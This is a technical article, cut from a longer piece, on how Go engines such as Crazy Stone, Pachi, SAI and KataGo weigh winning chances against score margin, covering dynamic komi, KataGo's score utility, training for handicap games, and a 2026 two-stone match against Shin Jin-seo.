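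More search didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller increased the limit from 100 to 102,400 trials, the success rate with the strong network rose and then fell. In the modified version of C.11, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 trials but switched to a losing move in longer searches. It gave the losing moves high winning probabilities throughout. Someone reviewing that game with KataGo could make the losing move and see no sign of a mistake.

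## Why not reward points, and what was tried instead?

An engine rewarded for its score margin would have a reason to take three points instead of one even in a game it was certain to win. The first Monte Carlo Go programs worked this way. *Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go* (Yoshimoto, Yoshizoe and colleagues, 2006) describes the basic method of the time. The program played many random games after each candidate move, averaged the final scores, and chose the move with the highest average. The leading programs soon switched to counting wins, and their developers then looked for other ways to stop the programs from giving points away.

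### Averaging the score

A score carries more information than a win or a loss. Suppose that the scores of random games follow a bell curve and that two moves differ only in their average score. In an even position, counting wins takes about 1.6 times as many random games to tell the moves apart as averaging scores does. When the program wins 97.7% of its random games, counting wins takes nearly 8 times as many, and at 99.87% it takes about 69 times as many. A program that averages scores can therefore still tell moves apart when it is far ahead.

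Chen (2004) argued against averaging anyway. It would make sense in a match for a dollar a point, Chen wrote, but a tournament rewards only the win, so a program should maximize its chance of winning. An invented example shows how far apart the two goals can be:

| | Results of the random games | Share won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 95% won by 0.5, 5% lost by 1.5 | 95% | +0.4 |
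| Attack | 20% won by 60, 80% lost by 12 | 20% | +2.4 |

A program that averages scores chooses the attack, even though the attack loses four games out of five. The same can happen in the engines that followed AlphaGo Zero, because their search averages the evaluations of many positions. Morandin and colleagues point out that a small chance of a huge win could then outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

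Dividing a move's average score by the spread of its scores removes part of the problem. An experimental Monte Carlo version of GNU Go ranked moves this way, and Baeckeroot (2006), in *MonteGNU. Stat questions*, asked whether this was equivalent to choosing by winning probability. Farnebäck (2006) replied in the same thread that the two are equivalent only if the scores follow a bell curve, which they don't.

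The criterion is the ratio m/s from the bell-curve model. In the example, it is 0.92 for the quiet move and 0.08 for the attack, which favors the quiet move. But suppose the quiet move's rare losses are by 40 points because a large group dies. Its average drops to −1.5 and its ratio to −0.17. The formula gives the quiet move a 43% chance of winning and the attack 53%, although the true chances are still 95% and 20%. Counting wins avoids this error because it works for any distribution of scores.

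It is harder to tell how much averaging scores weakened the early programs. In 2006, Crazy Stone still used the score as the value of each random game, according to Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. On a 9 by 9 board, the program won 25% of its games against GNU Go with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. Each figure comes from 100 games, so it could be off by about 9 percentage points. Coulom attributed most of the losses to tactical sequences too deep for the search, and he didn't test a version that counted wins.

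By November 2007 Crazy Stone was choosing moves by their winning rate. In his slides for a workshop in Japan, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, Coulom (2007) rated it above the classical programs on the full-sized board and titled one of the example games "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". But he had also added move patterns learned from human games, so the progress between the two versions doesn't show how much difference the change of reward made.

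### A network trained only on the score

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) described the claim that rewarding points fails as folklore. They found no evidence for it in the literature and tested it themselves. They modified Leela Zero to play on a 9 by 9 board and replaced the win or loss in training and search with the final score. They also removed a rule that let the program pass as soon as passing would win, because it now had to keep playing while it could still gain points.

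Training ran in cycles of 2,000 self-play games. After each cycle, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won at least 55% of them. The researchers therefore selected networks for winning, even though they trained them for points. They had decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles without a replacement, which happened after 1.4 million games.

The result was a consistent player, but not a strong one. Against four SAI networks of increasing strength, the best network had these results:

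| SAI network's Elo rating | Games won by the score-trained network |
|---|---|
| About 2000 | 98.5% |
| About 2500 | 92.5% |
| About 3000 | 48.0% |
| About 3500 | 15.5% |

It also lost 14 of 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers. Its only win came in one of the five games in which it had 20,000 rounds of search per move instead of 400. It had clear leads in several of its losses. Pasqualini and colleagues found that it seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result and didn't foresee such sacrifices by its opponent. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried for more points when a narrow win was available, and lost the game. The program in the invented example makes the same mistake when it chooses the attack over the quiet move.

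The usual argument against score rewards is that a single point can change the winner, which is supposed to make training unstable. The scale of the target suggests a more specific problem. Pasqualini and colleagues divided the score by 81, the number of intersections on the board, to get a target between −1 and 1. A two-point swing, enough to turn a half-point win into a loss, changes this target by only 0.025, but changes the usual win-or-loss reward from +1 to −1. A network can therefore predict the score quite accurately and still be wrong about the winner of a close game.

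This is one training run, and a different network size or learning rate might have improved the result. Still, it shows that replacing the reward in an otherwise successful design isn't enough to produce a strong player that also maximizes its score.

### Dynamic komi

Dynamic komi keeps the win as the reward but changes what counts as a win. Suppose a program is 20 points ahead and the spread of its random games is 12 points, so it wins about 95% of them. It can give the opponent 18 extra points in its calculations. It then wins a random game only if the real margin is more than 18 points, and its win rate falls to 56.6%. A move that gains two points raises this by 6.5 percentage points, to 63.1%. Without the extra komi, the same move would raise the win rate by only about 1.5 percentage points.

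Baudiš reports that Go players had long suggested this, but programmers were skeptical because it makes the evaluation deliberately inaccurate. A few tried it anyway, including the developers of Many Faces of Go and Aya. Baudiš compared three methods in Pachi.

The simplest is for handicap games only. The extra komi starts at a fixed number of points per handicap stone and shrinks steadily to zero:

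extra komi = 7 × handicap stones × (1 − move number / 200)

With six handicap stones, the program starts with an extra komi of 42 points. The extra komi falls to 21 points by move 100, and from move 200 on the program uses the real komi. The extra points count against the program if it has the handicap stones and in its favor if it gives them. The formula adds 7 points per stone, only half of the about 14 points that a handicap stone is worth, but anything between 4 and 14 points per stone worked about equally well.

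The other two methods respond to the position on the board and so also work in even games. Both use the linear formula for the first 20 moves, when the estimates are still unstable. After that, the score-based method looks at the average score of recent random games and changes the komi by a part of it, so that the average moves toward zero. This part depends on how full the board is:

rate = 1 / (1 + exp(20 × (share of the board filled − 0.75)))

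When half the board is full, the rate is 99%, so the komi cancels almost the whole average lead. At three quarters it is 50%, and at nine tenths only 5%. (Baudiš prints a plus sign before the 0.75, but that would keep the rate near zero throughout the game, so it is probably a misprint.)

The value-based method adjusts the komi according to the win rate instead. After each batch of random games, the program checks whether it is winning between 45% and 50% of them. If it is winning more, it makes the komi one point less favorable to itself, and if it is winning less, one point more favorable. Baudiš found that adjusting the komi several times during the search for a single move worked better than adjusting it once per move, even though the tree then mixes results for different komi values.

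This can go wrong near the end of the game, when the margin is almost certain. A program that is 10.5 points ahead may win nearly all its random games with an extra komi of 10 and nearly none with 11, so it would switch back and forth between the two. To prevent this, Baudiš added a ratchet. If the win rate falls below 45% while the program is giving its opponent extra points, it never gives that many again. In the example, the komi would then stay at 10 or below.

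The ratchet doesn't apply when the program is behind and gives itself bonus points, because Baudiš wanted it to keep trying to make the game even. He capped the bonus at 30 points and switched it off for the last 5% of the game so that the program could recognize a lost position and resign.

The band of 45% to 50% had the best results in his tests, which means that the program always played as if it were slightly behind. This solves the problem of indifference, but it also removes any preference for safety. The earlier bell-curve examples show the effect if the extra komi exactly cancels the lead or the deficit:

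| Situation | Real chance of winning | With the extra komi |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 10, ordinary move | 89.4% | 50.0% |
| Ahead by 10, safer move that costs 4 points | 93.3% | 15.9% |
| Behind by 10, ordinary move | 10.6% | 50.0% |
| Behind by 10, riskier move that costs 4 points | 19.1% | 40.1% |

In both situations, the program now chooses the move with the lower real chance of winning. Dynamic komi is therefore useful only if the program gains more from distinguishing moves more clearly than it loses from these choices.

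### Did dynamic komi make Pachi stronger?

Baudiš tested the methods in even games on the full-sized board:

| Pachi's method | Opponent | Minutes per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GNU Go | 3.6 | 27.3% ± 3.2 |
| Score-based | GNU Go | 3.6 | 26.3% ± 2.0 |
| Value-based | GNU Go | 3.6 | 29.0% ± 2.6 |
| Score-based | Pachi without dynamic komi | 3.6 | 46.0% ± 2.0 |
| Value-based | Pachi without dynamic komi | 3.6 | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
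| Value-based | Pachi without dynamic komi | 10 | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| Value-based | Pachi without dynamic komi | 20 | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| Value-based | Pachi without dynamic komi | 30 | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

The value-based method won 54.2% to 59.4% of its games against the same program without it. Against GNU Go, the gain was 1.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, although Baudiš believed from other tests that there was a small real improvement. Tests against a copy of the same program tend to exaggerate improvements. In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly (2012) report that doubling the computing power added 380 Elo points against Pachi itself but only 150 against a different program.

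The gains in handicap games were clearer. Both the linear and the value-based method considerably improved Pachi's results when it received one to six stones against GNU Go, but only the value-based method helped when Pachi gave the stones. Even with dynamic komi, Pachi benefited less from its extra stones than GNU Go at its lowest level did against the same opponent. Baudiš was unsure how meaningful this comparison was, since the GNU Go result came from two versions of the program playing each other.

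In the conference slides *Pachi*, Baudiš and Gailly (2011) called the value-based method promising but reported scaling problems. They replaced it with a combination that uses the linear formula early in a handicap game and later raises the komi against Pachi only when its win rate is above 85%. Under the bell-curve model, a program with an 85% chance of winning will still give up about one point for each point of spread it removes. The new method therefore keeps some preference for safety, and according to the slides it made Pachi "point-hungry in endgame". Without it, they write, Pachi often headed for a half-point win with moves that people consider silly.

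It also replaced an earlier attempt to reward points directly. Pachi had given the score a weight of 4% in the value of each random game, with the rest for the win or loss. If the score part runs from 0 for the heaviest loss to 1 for the biggest win, a win is always worth at least 0.96 and a loss at most 0.04. The program can then never give up more than about 4 percentage points of winning probability for a larger margin. (KataGo's utility also includes a limited reward for the score.)

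Whether dynamic komi removes slack moves is a separate question from whether it wins games. Nakamura and Ishida (2015), in *Finding Optimal Variations using Difference Games in MCTS*, tested this with 14 endgame problems. Each came in two versions with the same best move. In one version only that move wins, and in the other Black is so far ahead that any move wins, even a pass. They ran each program 100 times on every problem. They also tried a method of their own in libEGO, another Go program. It adds a second board with the colors reversed and searches both as one game, so that a lead on one board cancels the lead on the other. These are the averages over the 14 problems:

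| Program | Best move found when it decides the game | Best move found when the game is already won |
|---|---|---|
| Pachi | 100% | 48% |
| Pachi with dynamic komi | 98% | 62% |
| libEGO | 99% | 43% |
| libEGO with the reversed board | 66% | 71% |

Pachi found every best move when the game depended on it, so its misses in won positions weren't due to a lack of skill. This is good evidence for indifference to extra points, especially since an extra point adds no safety when even a pass wins. Dynamic komi helped unevenly. It raised the success rate from 20% to 79% on one problem but left it at zero on three others. The reversed board worked better in won positions and much worse in close ones, and it took about 7.5 times as long.

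### One network for many komi values

Dynamic komi was easy to add to programs that relied on random games, because they could score each game again with a different komi. A value network trained for a komi of 7.5 can't do this. Wu and colleagues solved this problem in 2017 by building a network with 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5.

They had the program play its training games until every point on the board belonged to one side. The final margin then determines the result for all 41 outputs. If Black finishes 7 points ahead on the board, the game counts as a win for Black at every komi up to 6.5 and as a loss from 7.5 upward. The outputs can also be used to estimate the lead. In the earlier sample position, Black's winning probability is 51.1% at a komi of 4.5 and 42.4% at 5.5, so Black's estimated lead on the board is about 5 points.

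Wu and colleagues used this network for a new form of dynamic komi and tested it in games where their program gave a handicap to a baseline program:

| Handicap | Wins without dynamic komi | Wins with dynamic komi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% |

The gain is between 6 and 11 percentage points. The network also predicted which side would own each point at the end of the game. A program with this network won 67.6% of its games against one with an ordinary value network. Learning about the score can therefore make an engine stronger even if it still chooses moves by their chance of winning.

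Morandin and colleagues object that deriving 41 results from a single game isn't robust. Their concern is reasonable, because the players choose their moves for one komi. Gambles and slack moves then distort the final margin, just as they distort KataGo's average score. As a result, the game can count as a loss at komi values where the losing side would have had a fair chance.

### SAI's lead and confidence

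SAI avoids this by playing additional training games at different komi values. Its network has two outputs in place of the single value. One is α, the number of points by which the player to move is expected to lead on the board. The other is β, the steepness of the logistic curve introduced earlier, which measures how certain that lead is. Together they give the winning probability for any number of points:

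P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (α + k + x)))

Here *k* is the komi, positive when White is to move and negative when Black is, and *x* is a number of imaginary bonus points. The formula gives the ordinary winning probability when *x* = 0 and the probability of winning by more than 10 points when *x* = −10.

Morandin and colleagues trained both outputs on wins and losses, without using the final score. This is difficult because many pairs of values give the same winning probability. A lead of 2 points with β = 1 and a lead of 20 points with β = 0.1 both give 88%. Separating them requires results from similar positions at different komi values. But if a game starts from an empty board with a very unusual komi, one side is losing from the first move, and the play may be too strange to learn from.

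SAI's solution was to branch games. The program first plays a normal game with a komi close to the fair one. Each position in that game has a 2% chance of becoming the start of a new game, with the komi adjusted so that the network estimates even chances for both sides. If White is 15 points ahead on the board, for example, Black gets about 15 points in compensation. Each point can then affect who wins, even in a position that would otherwise be decided. The results go into the training data with the new komi, and positions from the new games can start further branches. In the 9 by 9 version, there was one branch for every two complete games.

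In an earlier test on a 7 by 7 board, the network estimated the first player's lead at about 9 points, the accepted value for perfect play. Morandin and colleagues could not estimate both α and β accurately on that board without branching.

### Playing for points with SAI

Two settings, λ and μ, control how strongly SAI uses the formula to play for points. Both lie between 0 and 1, and λ is at least as large as μ. Each setting stands for a number of imaginary points. A setting of 0 means no points, 1 means enough to make the current position even, and 0.5 means enough to move the winning probability halfway from its real value to 50%. SAI then evaluates each future position by its average winning probability over the range between the two numbers of points.

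Suppose SAI is 10 points ahead with β = 0.4, which gives it a 98.2% chance of winning. A slack move would cost 3 points:

| Setting | Imaginary penalty | Value now | After the slack move | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | None | 98.2% | 94.3% | 3.9 |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | All values from 0 to 7.4 points | 90.5% | 75.9% | 14.6 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 10 points | 50.0% | 23.1% | 26.9 |

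With both settings at 0, SAI plays like Leela Zero and maximizes only its chance of winning. With both at 1, it treats each position it has to play from as even and plays for as many points as possible. SAI calculates the imaginary points once, from the current board position, and keeps them fixed during the search. If it recalculated them for each future position, a line in which it made a bad mistake would receive bonus points that partly hid the mistake.

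When SAI played purely for points as White against itself, its share of wins fell from 69.2% to 43.8%, while its winning margins grew by 6.6 points. The margins cover only the games that White won, so they leave out the additional losses. The bell-curve table for dynamic komi predicts those losses, because a leading player who treats the game as even no longer gives up points for safety. In games between equals, the lead is also seldom large enough to make playing for points safe.

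Morandin and colleagues got better results by having SAI play for points only while its winning probability was above 50%. It then kept most of its wins, as it also did in the matches against weaker networks described earlier. How many wins an engine loses by playing for a larger margin therefore depends heavily on the opponent and on when the engine starts doing so.

The imaginary points can also help an engine that is far behind. SAI then gets a bonus instead of a penalty, so it can tell good moves from bad ones even when its real chance of winning is close to zero. This can be harmful against an equal opponent, because the bonus also makes SAI avoid risky moves that would improve its chances. Ordinary good moves may be enough against a weaker opponent, who will lose points later in the game.

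In the researchers' tests, SAI recovered from severe disadvantages against weak opponents. It also beat a professional-level human player while giving away 6 points on top of the normal komi, a large handicap on a 9 by 9 board. But the recoveries varied between SAI networks, so a setting that rescued lost games for one network might not work for another.

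## How does KataGo value points, and what does that leave unchanged?

SAI plays for points by evaluating positions as if the score were different. KataGo keeps the real score and adds a reward for points to its utility, the number its search is designed to maximize on average. Winning still counts for most of the utility, and extra points add a limited amount. In the thread *KataGo new run*, David Wu describes his engine as "partly but not completely score maximizing".

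### The two parts of the utility

An appendix to Wu's paper gives the formulas. Let *x* be the final score margin from the engine's side, with komi included. The win utility is

u_win(x) = sign(x)

which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The score utility is

u_score(x) = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x0) / b)

Here *b* is the width of the board, *c* sets how much points matter, and *x0* is the score that counts as neutral. The arctangent is an S-shaped curve that rises fastest at zero and levels off at −π/2 and π/2, so the factor 2/π keeps the score utility between −c and +c. In KataGo's main 19-day training run, Wu started with c = 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

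The win utility rises by 2 between a certain loss and a certain win, so one percentage point of winning probability is worth 0.02. This gives an exchange rate between points and winning chances. On a full-sized board with c = 0.4, a sure gain above *x0* is worth this much:

| Points gained for certain | Score utility | Equivalent in winning probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.67 percentage points |
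| 10 | 0.123 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.207 | 10.3 |
| 50 | 0.308 | 15.4 |
| No limit | 0.400 | 20.0 |

The second ten points add only 4.1 percentage points, and the next thirty add about 5 more. Wu chose a curve that flattens so that KataGo would improve its score in simple, likely ways rather than pursue large gains that seldom happen. The invented attack that misled programs averaging the score won by 60 points in 20% of games and lost by 12 in the rest. With *x0* at zero, a 60-point win adds 0.322 and a 12-point loss subtracts 0.143. The average is 0.2 × 0.322 − 0.8 × 0.143 = −0.05, so the score utility counts against the attack even before the win utility includes the lost games.

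At the start of each search, KataGo sets *x0* to the average final score that its network predicts for the current position, so the steep part of the curve is always where the game is likely to end. If *x0* were always zero, a side 40 points ahead would be on the flat part, where another point is worth only 0.12 percentage points, and KataGo would again have little reason to prefer a three-point move to a one-point move. Because *x0* doesn't change during the search, a line that gains points scores above zero and a line that loses them scores below.

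The final score is still uncertain when KataGo evaluates a position, so its network predicts the score's mean and standard deviation. KataGo then averages the score utility over a bell curve with those two values, using a precomputed table to save time. This makes points a little less valuable when the result is uncertain. With a standard deviation of 8 points, one extra point at the center is worth 0.59 percentage points instead of 0.67, and with a standard deviation of 16 it is worth 0.47.

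The mean in this calculation is the average score of self-play, not the lead. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu explained that he worried using the lead instead would break the math of adding the two utilities. KataGo's search adds the two utilities for each position and averages the totals over the tree. This average replaces Q in the selection rule.

### What happens to slack moves and gambles

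The score utility greatly reduces the engine's indifference to lost points. The earlier slack move, which loses 3 points when the engine is 10 points ahead late in the game with a spread of 2, lowers the winning probability by only about 0.02 percentage points. A difference that small is easily lost among the network's errors. The score utility subtracts another 0.039 from the move's utility, equivalent to nearly 2 percentage points of winning probability, which makes the gap between the good move and the slack one more than 80 times as large.

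Risk preference is a different matter, because there the lost points buy a better chance of winning. The bell-curve examples included a gamble that costs 4 points and raises the spread from 8 to 16, and a safe move that costs 4 points and lowers it from 8 to 4. The next table applies KataGo's formulas to both, with c = 0.4 and *x0* at the expected score after the ordinary move:

| Situation | Winning probability | Change in win utility | Change in score utility | Total | KataGo's choice |
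|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 behind, gamble | 10.6% → 19.1% | +0.170 | −0.038 | +0.132 | Gamble |
| 40 behind, gamble | 0.00003% → 0.3% | +0.006 | −0.038 | −0.032 | Ordinary move |
| 10 ahead, safe move | 89.4% → 93.3% | +0.078 | −0.051 | +0.027 | Safe move |
| 40 ahead, safe move | Practically 100% for both | Below 0.000001 | −0.051 | −0.051 | Ordinary move |

An engine that maximizes only its winning probability would give up the 4 points in all four cases, at least if its estimates were exact. KataGo gives them up only in the two closer games, where doing so meaningfully improves its chances.

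By the same arithmetic, a pure win-maximizer takes this gamble whenever it is more than 4 points behind, but KataGo takes it only when it is between about 5 and 29 points behind. KataGo plays the safe move only with a lead of about 9 to 15 points, whereas the pure win-maximizer plays it with any lead above 8. With a 20-point lead, KataGo keeps its four points, even though the safe move would raise its winning probability from 99.4% to 99.997%.

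KataGo therefore still plays desperate moves. When it is 10 or 20 points behind, it will give up points to complicate the game, and if the attempt fails, it loses by more than it had to. The score utility mostly removes the hopeless attempts of a side that is very far behind. It also can't correct a misjudged threat. If the search wrongly gives a bad forcing move a 12% chance of winning in a position where quiet moves have 3%, the error adds 0.18 to the move's utility, enough to outweigh the loss of 10 points. The early passes in the adversarial games also came from a wrong estimate.

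### Cautious or aggressive?

When Wu announced KataGo on the computer-go mailing list on March 3, 2019, he said that putting significant weight on the score seemed to help, contrary to experience with older Monte Carlo programs. In the discussion that followed, participants made two opposite predictions about KataGo's style.

In the thread about Wu's paper, Brian Sheppard, who had written a Go program, called the score term "risk-averse" because its purpose is to keep all of the points, not to take risks for more. He was replying to the claim that playing for points encourages an engine to play more aggressively and dangerously by creating life-and-death problems, which are fights over whether a group of stones survives. Sheppard saw the term as a tiebreaker like the one he attributed to Pachi, in which a win or loss makes up 90% of a game's value and an S-shaped function of the margin makes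 up the other 10%. He had tried this design in his own program, and it worked.

KataGo's score term carries much more weight than Sheppard's formula suggests. With c = 0.4, the score utility can vary by 0.8 and the win utility by 2, so the score accounts for 29% of the total range. Unlike a tiebreaker, it can override a noticeable difference in winning probability.

Whether it makes KataGo more cautious depends on who is ahead. A trailing engine becomes more cautious, since it turns down long-odds gambles that a pure win-maximizer would accept. For a leading engine it's the other way round. It stops paying points for safety, and it may even take risks to win by more. Say KataGo can settle for a certain 20-point win or try to capture some stones. The attempt gains ten points 96% of the time, but in the other 4% a large group dies and KataGo loses by 20:

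| | Win utility | Score utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle for 20 points | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Try for 30 points | 0.92 | 0.11 | 1.03 |

By this formula, KataGo would try for ten extra points even if doing so lost one game in 25 that it could have won, because it accepts a risk of up to about 5%. A pure win-maximizer would not take that risk. So the person who predicted more dangerous play was partly right, at least for games in which KataGo leads.

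Sheppard's word "risk-averse" also doesn't quite fit the curve. The curve is symmetric at its center, so an even chance of gaining or losing ten points there leaves the expected score utility unchanged. A 10% chance of gaining 45 points combined with a 90% chance of losing 5 also averages zero points, but it lowers the expected score utility by 0.029. The reverse bet, a likely gain of 5 points with a small chance of losing 45, raises it by 0.029. The score utility alone therefore makes KataGo avoid small chances of large gains and accept small chances of large losses. Wu intended both effects, because he wanted the engine neither to chase large but unlikely gains nor to avoid large but unlikely losses. A large loss of points that also loses the game still lowers the win utility.

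Neither side of the exchange cited games. Reasoning from the curve can show which option KataGo should prefer if its estimates are right, but not how often such choices arise in actual games.

### Tests of the score utility

Two of Wu's reasons for adding the score utility concern training more than style. First, KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point on the board at the end of the game. Without a reward for score, an engine sometimes gives up territory it could trivially have kept, which makes those predictions harder to learn. Second, a search in a lopsided position gives the policy network little to learn from, because the win utility no longer separates the moves. A move that gains points in such a position would probably also be good in a close game, so rewarding it gives the policy network something useful to learn.

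To test this, Wu repeated the early part of training with the score utility switched off, while the network still predicted the score. The engine learned more slowly, and each search spread its trials more evenly over the moves, which supports the second reason. The effect on the ownership predictions was less clear. These runs went no further than strong amateur level and measured how quickly the engine improved, so they don't show whether the score utility led to fewer slack or desperate moves.

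A more direct test would take one trained KataGo network and play the same opponents with the score utility on and off, counting wins, final margins and points lost in won positions. SAI's developers did this with their own setting and found that SAI won by much larger margins but lost slightly more games. KataGo's score utility may lead to more or fewer losses than SAI's setting did. Even that test would understate the effect, because a network trained with the score utility has already learned to suggest moves that gain points. Separating the utility's effect on training from its effect during play would take a second full training run in which only the score utility differs.

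Wu's work on a famous Go problem suggests that the score utility is too weak when every point matters. Problem 120 in the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is a full-board position that many players consider the hardest Go problem ever composed. The task is to find the best possible score for both sides. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how Wu trained KataGo for a week on 28 GPUs, with about 70% of the self-play games starting from this problem or its variations.

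For these games, he set the komi of each starting position to the value KataGo then considered fair, plus a little random variation. This meant that KataGo had to play for the exact score to win. If the spread is 2 points and komi makes the game even, one extra point raises the winning probability by 19 percentage points, while the same point is worth less than one percentage point in the score utility. After a week, KataGo found new moves in the main line. The best line people had found gave Black a win by 3 points, but KataGo's new moves suggested a win for White by 1 or 2.

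Resetting the komi works well for a single problem, but in a real game it would remove any preference for safety, as dynamic komi does.

### The default settings

Later versions of KataGo split the score utility into two terms. A 2024 copy of the project's example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lists these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Weight of winning or losing | 1.00 |
| Weight of the static score term | 0.10 |
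| Weight of the dynamic score term | 0.30 |
| Shift of the dynamic center toward zero | 20%, up to a cap |
| Scale of the dynamic curve | 0.75 |

The weights add up to 0.4, the value used in the original run. The static term stays centered at an even score, while the center of the dynamic term moves toward the predicted result, though no longer all the way. If KataGo expects to win by 40 points, the dynamic center is at 32.

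The scale makes the dynamic curve steeper and narrower. If the scale multiplies the board's width, the curve is 0.75 × 19 = 14.25 points wide. A point at the center of the curve is then worth exactly as much as before, because 0.30/14.25 equals 0.4/19, but large gains lose value sooner.

As a side effect, shifting the center brings back some of the preference for safe play when ahead and for gambling when behind. The expected result for a side that is far ahead is now somewhat above the center, where the curve bends downward and uncertainty slightly lowers utility, while for a side that is far behind it is below the center, where the curve bends upward and uncertainty raises utility. For the gamble from 40 points behind, the dynamic term now subtracts only about 0.01, compared with 0.038 under the original formula. That is still more than the 0.006 gain in win utility, so KataGo still rejects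 the gamble, but by a smaller margin.

Other defaults also affect lopsided games. KataGo resigns when its win utility has been below −0.90, equivalent to a 5% chance of winning, for three turns in a row, even if it is only a point or two behind, unless the user sets a minimum deficit. When its winning probability is above 95%, it cuts its search to 40% of the normal length so that people don't have to wait. It therefore searches least in the positions where pure win-maximizers play slack moves, and relies more on its network to find the move that gains points. According to the file, users should turn this setting off for controlled tests.

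KataGo also gets a half-point bonus for humanlike play at the end of the game. Among moves that are equal in points, it avoids those that waste time inside its own territory. Another default discards moves that only delay a loss. Both rules deal with moves that annoy people but hardly change the score, so rewarding points would not have removed them.

Releases in 2025 and 2026 concentrated on parts of the engine other than the score utility. KataGo 1.16.0 added a new way to generate training data, and KataGo 1.16.4, from October 2025, added an experimental store of past evaluations. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5, from May 2026, list bug fixes, better support for Apple computers and experimental training of transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They don't list a change to the score utility. By late August 2026, the latest version was KataGo 1.18.1.

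The transformers came into general use that summer. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, the strongest of them significantly improved the company's game analysis with the same number of search trials and misread complicated fights less often. If more accurate play also makes final scores more predictable, games will be decided earlier on average, and more of KataGo's moves will depend on the score utility.

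### Training for games against weaker players

The score utility was KataGo's first remedy for handicap games. A player who gives four stones starts about 50 points behind, and a network trained like AlphaZero's rates almost every move from there as lost. Jane Street reports that such engines then play extremely weakly. With the score utility, KataGo can still distinguish good moves from bad ones. Wu wrote in 2019 that this let it play handicap games reasonably without other special methods, and linked to three example games.

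However, the score utility doesn't lead KataGo to choose positions that are difficult for a weaker opponent. The network's predictions still assume an equally strong opponent, and the reward for points makes the engine less likely to complicate the game when it is far behind.

KataGo didn't learn much about such games from its ordinary training either. In the 19-day run, 5% of the games had extra black moves at the start, up to three on a full-sized board. White received points to compensate in 90% of those games, so only one game in 200 left White at a disadvantage. Once one side's winning probability had been under 5% for five turns, KataGo also searched less and kept as few as a tenth of the positions for training.

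In January 2020, Wu described a second correction in *KataGo new run*. In a small part of the self-play games, one side now searched more than the other but started at a disadvantage, either a handicap or a large reverse komi, which gives extra points to the opponent. A new input to the network indicated which side it was playing.

The network learned from this in stages. The first thing it could learn was only that the side with more search won more often than the position seemed to justify. Then it learned that this difference was larger in messy positions than in simple ones. After that, the policy became more aggressive for the stronger side and more solid for the weaker one. Each side also had to adapt to the other, as the stronger side sought complications that would work even against an opponent trained to avoid them.

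An invented example shows how this changes the choice of move. White is 40 points behind after a quiet move and 44 behind after a complicated one, if both players are equally strong. Against a weaker opponent, White can expect to gain 15 points during the rest of the game from the quiet position, but 30 from the complicated one:

| | Expected score, equal opponent | Expected score, weaker opponent | Spread | Winning probability, weaker opponent |
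|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | −40 | −25 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Complicated move | −44 | −14 | 16 | 19.1% |

The score utility now also favors the complicated move, because that move leads to the better expected score. Only the network's predictions have changed, not the formula for the utility.

In an actual handicap game, both sides of KataGo's search get the same computation as usual. The only change is that White is labeled the stronger player and Black the weaker one, which shifts the network's predictions. Wu expected Black's moves in the search to be reasonable choices for someone with a huge lead who is afraid of being outplayed, such as solid moves that give up a few points to avoid a fight, rather than deliberately bad moves. The weaker side is still very strong by human standards. Wu put KataGo with little search above high amateur dan level, so the weaker side may not make the mistakes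 of a typical club player.

KataGo tends to invade the corners at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge. Earlier versions, like other engines that had learned only from self-play, began games with large handicaps by doing this in all four corners. The new version stopped doing so in handicap games but continued in even ones. Wu guessed that the invasion settles the corner too quickly and makes the game too easy for a weaker opponent.

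Players who saw the two games Wu posted liked the result. One amateur 1-dan was impressed that Black, a stronger player than himself, made no horrible blunders in the first game and still slowly lost a seven-stone advantage. Another player disagreed and pointed to two bad moves by Black, 106 and 108. If he was right, the game is less an example of patient pressure and more one of ordinary mistakes.

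The configuration file states that adjusting to the opponent's strength "greatly improves handicap strength", but neither the file nor Wu's posts give figures. Wu noted that he had only had a few days with the new version. The missing experiment is simple. The same network would give a fixed weaker opponent two to seven stones, with the adjustment on and off. Tests of Leela Chess Zero's odds networks included matches of this kind.

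In *gtp_example.cfg*, the assumed difference in strength can range from −3 to 3. The unit is apparently a doubling of search, so 3 would mean eight times as much. By default, KataGo sets the value automatically and limits it to 0.045 for each point of the opponent's lead. An 18-point lead therefore allows a value of about 0.8, or roughly 1.8 times as much search. KataGo makes this automatic adjustment only when it is playing, not when it is analyzing games, where the adjustment would shift the estimates in favor of the supposedly stronger side.

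### Two stones against Shin Jin-seo

A player in the 2020 thread wondered whether a future KataGo might beat top professionals while giving them four stones. In July 2026, KataGo lost a three-game match with a two-stone handicap to Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player.

| Game | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KataGo won | Not given |
| 2, July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 299 |
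| 3, July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

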